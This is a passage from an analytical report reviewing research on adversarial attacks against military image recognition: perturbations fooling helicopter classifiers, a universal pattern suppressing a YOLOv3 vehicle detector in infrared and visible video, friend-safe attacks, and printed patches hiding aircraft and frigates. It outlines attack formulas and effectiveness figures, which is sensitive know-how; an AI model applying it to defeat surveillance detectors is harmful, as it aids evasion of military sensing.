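| Scale of pixel values | Largest change at an epsilon of 0.4, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 102 |
| −1 to 1 | 51 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.4 |

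The last can almost be ruled out, because a change of 0.4 of a grey level disappears when software rounds pixel values to whole numbers, as it does when saving an ordinary 8-bit image. A change of 51 levels is possible, since some ready-made networks in TensorFlow, the machine-learning library that the researchers used, take values from −1 to 1. But the scale from 0 to 1 is the most common in this literature. On that scale, a medium grey of 128 can become a near-black 26 or a very light 230, so two neighbouring pixels that started out equal can end up 204 levels apart.

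Other researchers set much lower limits. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, by Jeong, Yang and colleagues from the technical university KAIST and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, uses an epsilon of 10 out of 255. The TNO experiment on military vehicles uses at most 8. Kurakin and colleagues found that above an epsilon of 32, their single-step noise began to make everyday photographs hard for people to recognise.

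Epsilon is only an upper limit, however, and methods other than the fast gradient sign method may change most pixels far less. Noise is also easier to see against an even sky than against a forest, and helicopters in flight are usually photographed against the sky.

"Unproblematic" could also mean that a viewer still recognises the helicopter, even if the picture looks odd. A large, dark silhouette can remain recognisable under heavy noise, much as the handwritten digits of Goodfellow and colleagues did at an epsilon of 0.25. At 102 levels, the helicopter may well remain recognisable in many pictures, but a viewer is very unlikely to miss the graininess if the attack changes most pixels by anything near that limit.

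Showing the images to people would settle this. Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*, did so with images from black-box attacks limited to 100 attempts, and report that the attacks deceived humans in 82.68 per cent of cases. Lee and colleagues mention no such trial in their abstract, so their claim about the human eye can be treated only as their own impression.

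### What two classes and close-up pictures leave untested

With only two classes, a misclassified attack helicopter is always labelled a transport, which is what the attacker wants. With twenty types, the network might mistake an Apache for another attack helicopter. Most papers would count that as a success, but an air-defence crew would still be warned of an attack helicopter. More classes also create more possible wrong answers, so the overall error rate could well be higher than with two. The 90.1 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low for a larger system.

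The attack can't hide the helicopter, because neither class represents an empty picture. In a surveillance system, a detector would first have to find the helicopter and crop it out of the scene. It would still do so when the classifier got the type wrong, so the analyst would see a box around the helicopter with the wrong label.

The 2020 classifiers relied on wheels and air intakes, which are too small to detect when the helicopter is far away and covers few pixels. If a wheel's diameter is 1/25 of the helicopter's length, the wheel is 8 pixels wide when the helicopter is 200 pixels long, but only one pixel wide when it is 25 pixels long. From straight above, the fuselage may also hide the wheels. A network trained for distant or overhead views would have to use other features, and could be easier or harder to fool.

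Yuk and Cho (2023), in *Research Trends on Deep Learning-based Image Detection of Weapon Systems*, raise the same problem for training images. They write that air defence software needs pictures of aircraft from the front, the side and below, while software for satellite images of airfields needs them from above. Their review covers three years of published South Korean work. One team collected 500 internet pictures of each of four countries' main battle tanks. Another took 3,538 frames from film of an F-16 at an air show. Yuk, who serves in the air force, and Cho, of the Korea National Defense University, explain that secrecy prevents researchers from publishing results based on real reconnaissance images, and they judge that this is why earlier studies used public pictures.

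To support their claim to novelty, Lee and colleagues contrast their work with earlier attacks on "publicly available internet data" and see a significant absence of studies on real military data and models. They call their helicopters real but do not state in the abstract where the photographs came from. If the photographs also came from the internet, they differ from those in earlier papers in what they show, but not in how closely they resemble reconnaissance images. However, Kim, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the Agency for Defense Development, had already studied attacks on infrared detectors in *Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning-Based Infrared Object Detection* (2021).

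A study from Yonsei University in Seoul, *AI-Driven Adaptive Camouflage Pattern Generation for Helicopter Detection Evasion* (2026), attacks a detector, whose task is closer than a classifier's to that of a surveillance system. The researchers pasted helicopter cut-outs onto pictures of sea, mountains, cities, desert and sky, and trained a version of YOLOv8 to find them. An image generator then repainted each helicopter in colours taken from its background. With a required overlap of 0.5 between predicted and true boxes, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.8175 to 0.0196, and its recall from 71 to 3 per cent.

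These figures show something different from the 90.1 per cent, although they look more impressive. The researchers used the detector to locate the helicopter but did not compute the pattern to mislead it, so the method is closer to automated camouflage than to an adversarial attack in the usual sense. The repainted area also extends beyond the helicopter's outline, which real paint could not do. The software therefore partly erases the helicopter from the picture, and a human might miss it too. A real helicopter would also need repainting whenever its background changed, for example from mountains to sea.

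The detector's starting score may also be a poor guide to its performance on new images. The study trained the detector on 736 of its 920 composite pictures. If the 751 repainted pictures all came from those 920, at least 567 were versions of pictures the detector had already seen. The researchers also tried a detector described as specialised in military helicopters. Its mAP fell by 89.6 per cent, from 0.1178 to 0.0123, but it had missed most of the helicopters even before the repainting.

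### Fooling the enemy's model but not one's own

An army that alters the appearance of its helicopters may confuse its own recognition software as well as the enemy's. Hyun Kwon, one of the researchers behind the 2024 helicopter attack, had studied this problem with Yoon and Choi in *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* (2017). They looked for changes that mislead an enemy classifier while a friendly one still gives the right answer.

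Their method minimises two quantities together, the probability that the friendly model is wrong and the probability that the enemy model is right. With the loss $J$ used earlier for the gradient method, a simplified version is

$$L = J_{\text{own}}(x', y) - c\, J_{\text{enemy}}(x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $y$ its true label and $c$ the weight given to deceiving the enemy. The first part is small when one's own model reads the image correctly. The second lowers the total as the enemy's model moves away from the truth. The attacker adjusts the image to make $L$ as small as possible while keeping the change slight.

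The toy classifiers from the first section show why this can work. Both score the tank at +6, and their weights agree in sign at 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels. The attacker changes 6,000 of those pixels by 0.01 each, which lowers both scores to 0. The attacker also changes the 1,000 pixels where the signs differ, again by 0.01 each, which lowers the enemy's score to −1 and raises the friendly one to +1. The enemy's model now classifies the tank as a truck, while the friendly one still classifies it correctly, though its confidence drops from 99.8 to 73 per cent. If the signs agree at only 6,000 pixels, the same method gives scores of −4 and +4, and the friendly model is 98 per cent confident.

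Similarity between models therefore makes transfer attacks easier, but it also makes it harder to fool an enemy's model without fooling a friendly one. Two armies that adapted the same public network would find it hard to make friend-safe attacks against each other, and if their models were identical, such attacks would be impossible.

On MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, the 2017 method misled the enemy classifier every time, and the friendly one made no errors. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, got the same result on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They report average distortions of 2.18 for targeted attacks and 1.54 for untargeted ones on MNIST, and 49.02 and 27.61 on CIFAR10.

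The CIFAR10 figures look far worse, probably because they are on a different scale. If distortion means the square root of the summed squared changes, as is usual, 49.02 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image comes to about 0.9 per value. That would destroy the image on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figure must refer to the scale from 0 to 255, where it is less than one grey level. The 2.18 on MNIST comes to 0.08 per pixel, which makes sense only on the scale from 0 to 1 and equals about 20 grey levels.

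Kwon and colleagues propose a battlefield use for the attack, but a perfect score on digits and thumbnails is weak evidence that it would work there. Computing the loss requires at least the enemy model's outputs, which an army usually can't get from a classified system. Keeping its own model from being fooled is easier than fooling the enemy's and may not need a special attack, because an army knows its own disguises and can retrain its software on photographs of them. The friend-safe method would be more useful among allies, who may run different models and might not be willing to retrain them for every new pattern.

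In 2025, Kwon and Jang-Woon Baek addressed the harder part of the problem in a Neurocomputing paper on black-box adversarial examples that protect one specific model while misleading others. *Only My Model On My Data* (2024) has the same goal for a civilian purpose, letting an authorised classifier read private pictures that unauthorised ones misread. Its method computes the changes to an image without using the unknown models. It disturbs the internal features that the image produces in a network, while a second part of the loss protects the authorised classifier's answer, and it relies on transfer to fool the unknown models. The 2024 researchers recommend the method especially for tasks with many classes, so distinguishing attack from transport helicopters, with only two classes, would be an unfavourable case.

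## One faint pattern against nine vehicles in visible and infrared video

Van Lier and colleagues at TNO attacked a detector that searches video of a wide landscape for distant vehicles, whereas the South Korean attack fooled a classifier with pictures of helicopters. They computed one faint pattern, added it to every frame, and measured how well the detector still found vehicles 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. They did this in visible light and in mid-wave infrared (MWIR), a heat-sensing band that cameras can use by day and night.

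The researchers call their pattern a "patch", but it covers the whole frame and changes no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 grey levels. In this report's terms, it is a universal perturbation, and the attack is digital and white-box.

### The vehicles and the footage

The videos come from the ATR (automatic target recognition) Algorithm Development Image Database. The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate filmed them, in 2006 according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). SENSIAC (2008), the distributor at the time, opened the database to the public in August 2008. DSIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense, now distributes it as a 185-gigabyte download. According to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), the database has 189 infrared and 97 visible sequences, each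 with 1,800 frames, typically of 640 by 480 pixels.

Seven of the nine vehicles are Soviet military designs: the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the wheeled BTR-70 and BRDM-2, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the 2S3 self-propelled gun, and an MT-LB tractor towing a howitzer. The other two are a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove around a circle 100 metres across at about 16 kilometres an hour while the cameras filmed for a minute, capturing it from nearly every side. The army repeated this at ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500, and TNO used the videos up to 4,500 metres.

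The database is one of the few public sources that show real armoured vehicles at known distances, but it differs from drone footage. TNO's formula for a vehicle's height in the image uses only its real height and its range, which suits a camera near the ground but not one looking down. The videos also include no rain or haze. Armed forces have richer material. *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020) describes a US Air Force collection at Eglin that includes footage from aircraft and towers in several wavebands, much of it classified. A detector trained on such footage might be considerably better than TNO's.

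### How the pattern takes shape

TNO's researchers started with a version of YOLOv3 already trained to detect everyday objects. They trained it further on one frame from every half second of video, making separate detectors for infrared by day, infrared by night and visible light. They enlarged the images to 800 by 800 pixels, a size at which YOLOv3's grids produce 39,375 candidate boxes per frame.

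The method comes from Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, whose title stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". Like the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues, it adjusts the image in many small steps. In the universal version, the attacker starts with a random pattern $\eta$, adds it to a training frame $x_t$, and computes the loss $J$ as if the correct answer were "no objects", written $\emptyset$. Then the attacker moves every value of the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers this loss:

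$$\eta_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{\eta_t - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\eta} J(\theta, x_t + \eta_t, \emptyset)\big)\big\}$$

The Clip operation again enforces the limit $\epsilon$. TNO's step size $\alpha$ was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value needs over 300 steps in the same direction to get from zero to the limit of 8/255. Over thousands of frames, changes that lower the detector's confidence in most frames accumulate, while changes that lower it in only one tend to cancel out.

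A universal perturbation can be much weaker than one computed for a single image. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues tested both kinds on PASCAL VOC, a public set of everyday photographs, at nearly the same epsilon as TNO's. Separate perturbations for each image lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.83 to 0.003, while a universal one lowered it to 0.14. But the universal pattern takes about a thousandth of a second to apply, which makes it practical for live video.

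TNO chose its epsilon by trying every value from 4/255 to 11/255 on daytime infrared video. Without a pattern, the detector had an mAP of 0.59 and a recall of 0.70. At 8/255, the mAP fell to 0.03 and the recall to 0.04. That recall would still leave about 12 detections in a ten-second pass.

Weaker patterns gave less consistent results. At 4/255 the mAP fell by a third, to 0.39, although recall rose slightly to 0.72 and precision rose from 0.72 to 0.85. If TNO calculated precision and recall regardless of vehicle type, the detector may still have found the vehicles but misidentified their type more often. Recall was also lower at 5/255 (0.14) than at 6/255 (0.37) or 7/255 (0.21), although a larger epsilon should help the attacker. This suggests that chance in computing each pattern affects the results a good deal, so small differences between results in this experiment are weak evidence.

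The researchers settled on 8/255 because the pattern became more visible from 9/255 upwards. They judged this by looking at the images themselves, and admit that trained operators might notice the pattern even at 8/255. (Software might also notice its unusually fine texture.)

The pattern would also be difficult to insert in practice, because it has separate values for each colour channel and the cameras' video is grey. TNO copied each grey frame into the three channels that YOLOv3 expects. An attacker who tampers with the camera's output can add only one value per pixel, so they would have to add the full pattern after the copying, inside the computer that runs the detector. A purely grey pattern might work nearly as well, but TNO did not test one.

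### Distances and vehicles that the pattern had not met

In the first test, van Lier and colleagues computed the pattern only from videos at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other seven ranges. The average mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. At 1,000 metres it fell from 0.86 to 0.09, and at 2,000 metres from 0.81 to 0.05. The smallest proportional drop was 78 per cent, at 2,500 metres, where the mAP fell from 0.69 to 0.15.

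Two controls show that the pattern's arrangement matters as well as its strength. Uniform random noise within the same limits reduced the mAP by less than 1 per cent. The trained pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced it by 16 per cent, so shuffling removed most of the attack's effect. The shuffled pattern probably did more damage than the random noise because the attack drives many values to the limit, while uniform noise spreads them evenly between the limits. If every value were at plus or minus 8 grey levels, the typical change would be 8, compared with 4.6 for uniform noise.

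The abstract gives the median cut across the ranges as more than 95 per cent, but the seven cuts in the paper's table have a median of 89.9 per cent. The table gives the mean as 88.6 per cent, although its figures average 89.6. A cut of nearly 90 per cent is still severe, but anyone who quotes the abstract will overstate the effect.

Even without an attack, the detector was weak at long range, with an mAP of 0.40 at 4,000 metres and only 0.10 at 4,500. The pattern reduced the mAP at 4,500 metres to zero, a cut of 100 per cent, but vehicles at that distance would mostly have escaped detection without it. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes the vehicles in this database as very small and distorted, with background and clutter filling most of the image. Factors other than range also affect detection, because the detector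 did slightly better at 3,500 metres than at 3,000. *A comparison of target detection algorithms* (Mahalanobis and McIntosh, 2019) graded the same infrared images by local contrast as well as by the number of pixels on the target.

The baseline may even overstate the detector's accuracy. TNO describes no separate test videos and measured performance on all 1,800 frames of every video, including those that supplied the training frames. A test frame was therefore rarely more than a quarter of a second from a training frame, and in that time the vehicle moved about a metre. The detector would probably have done worse on unfamiliar terrain. None of this accounts for the attack's effect, however, since the pattern reduced mAP by at least 90 per cent at 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where the detector worked well.

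For the second test, the researchers computed a pattern from videos of the BMP-2 and the SUV only, and applied it to the other seven vehicles. They did this separately for each type of video, with these average precisions before and after the attack:

| Vehicle | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.09 | 0.93 → 0.20 |
| 2S3 | 0.83 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.33 |
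| ZSU-23-4 | 0.71 → 0.02 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.11 |
| BTR-70 | 0.76 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.10 | 0.92 → 0.41 |
| BRDM-2 | 0.78 → 0.04 | 0.32 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.24 |
| MT-LB | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| Pickup | 0.37 → 0.01 | 0.51 → 0.03 | 0.52 → 0.02 |
| Mean cut as published | 97% | 87% | 75% |

The abstract again claims a median cut above 95 per cent. That is correct for infrared by day (97.1 per cent), but the medians are 89.3 per cent for infrared by night and 78.1 per cent for visible light. The attack fell well short of hiding every vehicle in visible light, where the BTR-70 kept an average precision of 0.41.

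The detector barely recognised the MT-LB even without an attack. The 2024 study that dates the footage left out both the MT-LB and its howitzer because they always appear together and one often hides part of the other, which probably explains the poor recognition too. Omitting the MT-LB would change the mean cuts above by only about a percentage point.

The pattern was made without footage of the seven vehicles, but the detector had trained on all nine. The cameras were the same, and much of the terrain probably was too. The test is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need footage of every vehicle, but weaker evidence that the pattern would work at a new site, where the background could change the detector's response.

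### What the operator would see

Van Lier and colleagues fear that an empty screen would arouse suspicion. Whether it would depends on the place, since an operator watching a remote field might see no boxes for hours on an ordinary day.

The screen might still show some boxes. At 8/255, the precision in the first trials was 0.09. Combined with the recall of 0.04, that would mean the detector drew about 4 correct boxes and 40 wrong ones for every 100 vehicles. The true number of wrong boxes could be much smaller, because averages don't convert exactly into counts, and TNO may have recorded a precision of zero wherever the detector drew no boxes.

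Some evidence supports the researchers' suggestion that an attacker could suppress only chosen types of object. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a perturbation made a detector label a stop sign as an umbrella while still detecting the person and the car in the picture. But the attacker computed that perturbation for a single image and knew where the stop sign was in it. It would be harder to make a universal pattern that suppressed tanks but not cars wherever either appeared.

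### When the pattern moves to another camera

The pattern lost much of its effect when TNO applied it to another type of video. The mean cuts in mAP were:

| Pattern computed on | Applied to infrared, day | Applied to infrared, night | Applied to visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that a pattern made for one camera fails on another. A visible camera mostly records reflected light, while an MWIR camera also records the heat that objects give off, so a hot engine can stand out in infrared but be invisible in a photograph. A network trained on one kind of image likely relies on features that the other lacks.

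But each type of video had its own detector, so a pattern moved from infrared to visible light was tested on a different model as well as different images. Day and night infrared use the same waveband, yet the daytime pattern achieved a cut of only 39 per cent at night, compared with 87 per cent for the pattern computed on night video. This suggests that the waveband isn't the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the detector either, because the sun warms vehicles and the ground during the day, which changes how they look in infrared.

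Changing the detector can cause a loss of this size by itself. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues kept the photographs the same and changed only the model. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 cut its mAP by 99 per cent, while those computed on four other detectors, including a YOLOv3 with a different internal network, cut it by only 5 to 33 per cent. TNO's cuts of 2 to 42 per cent after a change of video look similar. The comparison is rough because TNO's three detectors shared a design and starting parameters, which should have made transfer easier, and Chow and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every image, which may transfer worse than a universal one.

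Two further experiments could separate the causes. TNO could train two detectors on the same daytime infrared video from different random starts and apply the pattern computed on one to the other, so that any loss of effect would come from the change of detector. It could also train a single detector on all three types of video, compute the pattern on infrared frames and apply it to visible ones, so that any loss would come from the change of images. If the detector is the main cause, an army that suspects an enemy has a copy of its model might be able to spoil the enemy's pattern by retraining, but if the sensor is, the army would need a second kind of camera.

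A physical attacker has to make one object that misleads detectors in both visible and infrared video, whereas an attacker who can alter the two feeds directly could compute a separate pattern for each. *CDUPatch* (Long, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that boards of different colours also look different in infrared, so one choice of colours affects both images. The team includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science. *MEC-Patch* (2026) instead selects from a library of industrial materials whose appearance in both bands is known, and tests the result on detectors from YOLOv3 to YOLOv11.

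*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine a visible and an infrared image of the same scene. On drone images of vehicles, a patch computed on a YOLOv8 detector succeeded in 89 per cent of cases against that detector, 91 per cent against a second and 59 per cent against a third. An attack can therefore still work on a different detector when the type of imagery stays the same. This doesn't establish that TNO's pattern would also work, because the pattern had to stay within 8 grey levels, a limit that doesn't apply to the patch.

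### Newer detectors

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and van Lier and colleagues say they don't know how well the attack would work on newer detectors with a higher mAP. Their results give some reason to expect a smaller drop in average precision. The attack was weakest in visible light, where the detector performed best. At night, it cut average precision by 80 per cent for the easily recognised 2S3 and by 99 per cent for the poorly recognised BRDM-2. In daytime infrared, however, it cut average precision to zero even for vehicles the detector had recognised well, such as the T-72.

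The detector's design affects how well an attack works, too. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation against SSD512, another older detector. It lowered SSD512's mAP from 0.80 to 0.46, a much smaller drop than YOLOv3's on the same photographs, although both attacks were white-box.

TNO presented its experiment at a 2024 defence conference of the optics society SPIE. The next year's proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (SPIE, 2025), contain no direct sequel. TNO's paper on adversarial AI in that volume was *AutoDetect*, which concerns poisoned training data. *Vision Transformers* (2025), from the same session, covers visible patches rather than faint patterns across the frame.

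The closest later work concerns detectors built on transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the relations between parts of an image. These detectors, such as DETR and DINO, predict objects directly, without the large grid of candidate boxes that YOLOv3 uses. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared digital attacks that use no patch, with support from a European Defence Fund project. They found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. One reason, according to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), is that TOG and similar attacks manipulate proposed regions, preset boxes or objectness scores, which transformer detectors lack.

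This protects an army against patterns computed on an older detector, but not necessarily against an enemy who has captured the transformer and can compute a new attack on it. *Corrupting Attention* attacks the attention mechanism and reports success against both DETR and DINO. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* presents a method that works on both transformers and conventional detectors. TNO's white-box assumption gives the attacker this kind of access to the detector, so a modern version of its experiment would have to compute the pattern on the newer model.

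Much simpler software might still find the vehicles. Van Lier and colleagues note that their attack doesn't apply to systems without deep learning, such as detectors of moving objects. All the vehicles in these videos were moving. A basic motion detector subtracts each frame from the next, and a pattern that is identical in both cancels out:

$$(x_{t+1} + \eta) - (x_t + \eta) = x_{t+1} - x_t .$$

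Subtracting one frame from another removes the pattern if the camera is fixed and the pattern doesn't push pixels past black or white. On a moving drone, the software first has to shift the frames so that the ground lines up. This misaligns the pattern between frames, so some of it remains in the difference. A parked tank would not show up in the difference.

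## Patches that hide parked aircraft and warships

Four years before its experiment with vehicle videos, TNO tried to hide aircraft with a visible patch, a method that doesn't require access to the enemy's video feed. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) looked for an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to fit over something as large as an aircraft or a ship and may leave its outline recognisable. If operators check only the boxes the detector draws, a patch that misleads the detector might be enough, even if it covers only a small part of the aircraft.

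The researchers carried out a white-box attack on YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3. They used a version already trained on DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 satellite and Google Earth images. They cut the images into tiles, computed the patch on 2,200 tiles that contained aircraft, and tested it on another 850.

In each round, their software pasted the current patch onto every aircraft in a batch of tiles, with random changes of angle, size and contrast. It then computed the loss

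$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

and changed the patch's pixels to lower it, leaving the detector as it was. $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, so lowering it suppresses the detector's most confident box. $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to lose. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much these two count.

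### Size, position and number

Any patch hides part of the aircraft, so the researchers also tested squares of random coloured noise of the same size. These are the average precisions:

| Patch | Random noise | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Large (a fifth of the aircraft's box in width and height), on the aircraft | 0.523 | 0.056 |
| Small (a tenth), on the aircraft | 0.940 | 0.378 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 0.990 | 0.833 |

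Without a patch, the average precision is 1 by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered images as the ground truth. Aircraft that the detector missed in those images don't count.

The large patch hid the aircraft almost completely, but noise of the same size alone lowered the detector's average precision by nearly half. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, since noise lowered average precision by only 0.06 and the computed pattern lowered it by a further 0.56. In one image of jet fighters, the detector gave those with adversarial patches confidences of 0.14 or less, so it would still have missed all of them if its threshold had been lowered from 0.4 to 0.2.

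Two smaller patches hid the aircraft no better than the single small patch, which had about the same total area. A patch in duller colours, meant to be less conspicuous, had much less effect than the colourful one.

The pattern also has to suit the size of the patch. When the researchers shrank the large pattern to the small size, average precision fell only 0.24 further than with noise, less than half the effect of the pattern computed for that size. This limits a printed sheet, whose size is fixed, when it is used on aircraft of different sizes. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) report in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that Lu and colleagues met the same problem in a 2021 attack on aircraft detectors. A patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft was too small to affect a large one, so Lu's team scaled the patch to the target.

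Adhikari and colleagues did not print the patch or test it on another detector. They expected a printed patch to work about as well, because printed patches had already hidden people from detectors. But those people stood fairly close to the camera, so that result is weak evidence that a printed patch would hide an aircraft seen from high above.

### Less conspicuous colours

Two researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra considered the Dutch patches too conspicuous for military use and too large to fit on an aircraft. The objection about size applies mainly to the large patch, which would be 7 to 8 metres across. That is about twice the width of a Boeing 737-800's fuselage, which is just under 4 metres wide and would roughly match the small patch.

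In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022), Wise and Plested tried to make patches that people would overlook. Their method combines updates that increase the detector's errors with updates that move the patch's colours closer to those of the area it covers, using a measure of perceived colour difference. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

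Without a patch, the mAP for aircraft was almost exactly 1. A plain white square lowered it to 0.69, a patch without colour limits to 0.073, and the colour-limited patch to 0.067. The colour-limited patch had a colour distance of 2,855 from the picture underneath, about a third less than the unrestricted patch's 4,347.

A reduction of a third doesn't make a patch imperceptible, and Wise and Plested report no test with human viewers. Their preliminary trials suggest that very faint patches would fail, since the faintest one hid the aircraft no better than the white square. As they gave more weight to matching the colours, the colour distance fell from 2,635 to 1,809 to 854, but the mAP rose from 0.11 to 0.36 to 0.68.

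The evidence is also limited to five everyday photographs from COCO, none of them an overhead surveillance image. The researchers computed a separate patch for each photograph and tested it on that same one. They also used these five to choose their settings. In the longer runs, the result ranged from 0.07 to 0.40 when they changed only how quickly the update steps shrank. They did not print a patch or try one on a second detector, though they recommend a black-box test.

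### Ten detectors compared

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, is the most informative study of how patches transfer between detectors. Its attack, AP-PA, lowers the average objectness score of all detected objects, whereas the Dutch method lowered only the highest score. The researchers computed a patch on each of ten detectors and tested every patch on all ten.

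The table gives average precisions for six of the detectors. YOLOv5x is the largest of five YOLOv5 versions in the study. Swin Transformer is the only one built on a transformer.

| Detector under attack | Noise patch on the aircraft | Patch computed on this detector | Patches computed on the nine others | Patch computed on this detector, beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 to 0.66 | 0.21 |
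| SSD | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.69 | 0.30 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.65 |
| YOLOv5x | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.58 |

Lian and colleagues report in their abstract that average precision fell by up to 87.86 per cent in white-box attacks and 85.48 per cent in black-box ones. Both figures match the gap between the noise patch and the best adversarial patch on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version in the study. They took their YOLOv2 from the same public source as the Dutch team, so the near-total failure to detect aircraft in both studies may reflect the weakness of one old model. On Swin Transformer, patches computed on other detectors lowered average precision by only 0.03 to 0.10 more than noise did.

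Lian and colleagues conclude that how well a patch transfers depends on how robust the attacked detector is, and their figures support this. YOLOv2 did badly against patches computed on most other models, while YOLOv5x held up fairly well even against the patch computed on it. For an army that doesn't know the enemy's software, the age of the enemy's detector may therefore matter more than which substitute model the army uses to compute its patch.

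White-box access didn't always give the strongest attack. The patch computed on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, left that detector's average precision at 0.84, while the patch computed on YOLOv3 lowered it to 0.75. The search for a pattern can evidently end in a poor solution, so a single white-box experiment may understate how badly a detector can fail.

Newer detectors fared worse when the patch lay beside the aircraft, which is surprising because the Dutch patch had little effect there. The reason is unclear because the two teams used different losses and may have used different patch sizes and distances. Lian and colleagues ran no noise control for this position because the patch covers nothing. But a bright pattern on the ground might cause false boxes, which also lower average precision. In the Dutch control, noise beside the aircraft left average precision at 0.99, so this effect is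 probably small for noise, though it may be larger for a computed pattern.

Lian and colleagues also tested physical copies of their patches. They photographed the patches and pasted the photographs into an overhead image, and they tried the patches on model aircraft at several angles and distances. They give examples but no success rate, so the results show that the attack can work on model aircraft but not how often it does.

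In *CBA* (2023), Lian's group moved the whole pattern into the background. Their method masks out the aircraft and changes only the pixels around it. The group reports that it beat earlier methods in both white-box and black-box tests, and that it also worked physically under changing light and viewing angles. A pattern on the ground doesn't have to fit a curved fuselage, and the aircraft can leave without it. But a human analyst would probably notice a large pattern on an airfield. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites another physical background patch against aerial detectors, published by Li and colleagues in 2025.

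### Frigates that pass as civilian ships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) began similar work on warships in 2019. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to distinguish military from civilian ships. They then trained a second network, the generator, to draw patterns over parts of a warship so that the classifier would label it civilian. As in the South Korean helicopter attack, the patterns change only the label the classifier assigns.

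The 2019 patterns worked very well against the classifier that the generator had trained on. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) tested whether they would work on others in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*. They trained seven classifiers of one common design, ResNet, with 18 to 101 layers. Three trained on 93,000 photographs of many kinds of military and civilian ship, and the other four on only 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships. The photographs came from a website for ship enthusiasts, so they were not overhead imagery. As a control, the researchers pasted pieces of cruise ships or a checkerboard onto the frigates, and all the classifiers still confidently labelled them as military.

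The patterns transferred poorly between networks. A pattern computed on the 18-layer network with the narrow training set fooled that network on five of six test images, but fooled the 34-layer network trained on the same pictures on only one. It had no effect on the three networks with the broad training set. A pattern computed on the 18-layer network with the broad set fooled the 18-layer network with the narrow set on one image of six. The 50-layer network with the narrow set was more vulnerable than the researchers expected, and they call for more tests to find out why.

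Six images are too few for firm conclusions. If they were a random sample, one success in six would be compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and no successes would be compatible with a rate as high as 46 per cent.

Løkken and colleagues then trained one generator against four networks at once, with the more modest goal of pushing each network's confidence in "military" below 25 per cent on the training images. They argue that this would help a warship because users want the classifier to be confident before they raise an alarm. Each of the four networks labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military. Because the generator was trained against these same networks, the test shows that one pattern can weaken several known classifiers but provides no evidence about an unknown one.

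### Why fading hurts a pattern more than noise

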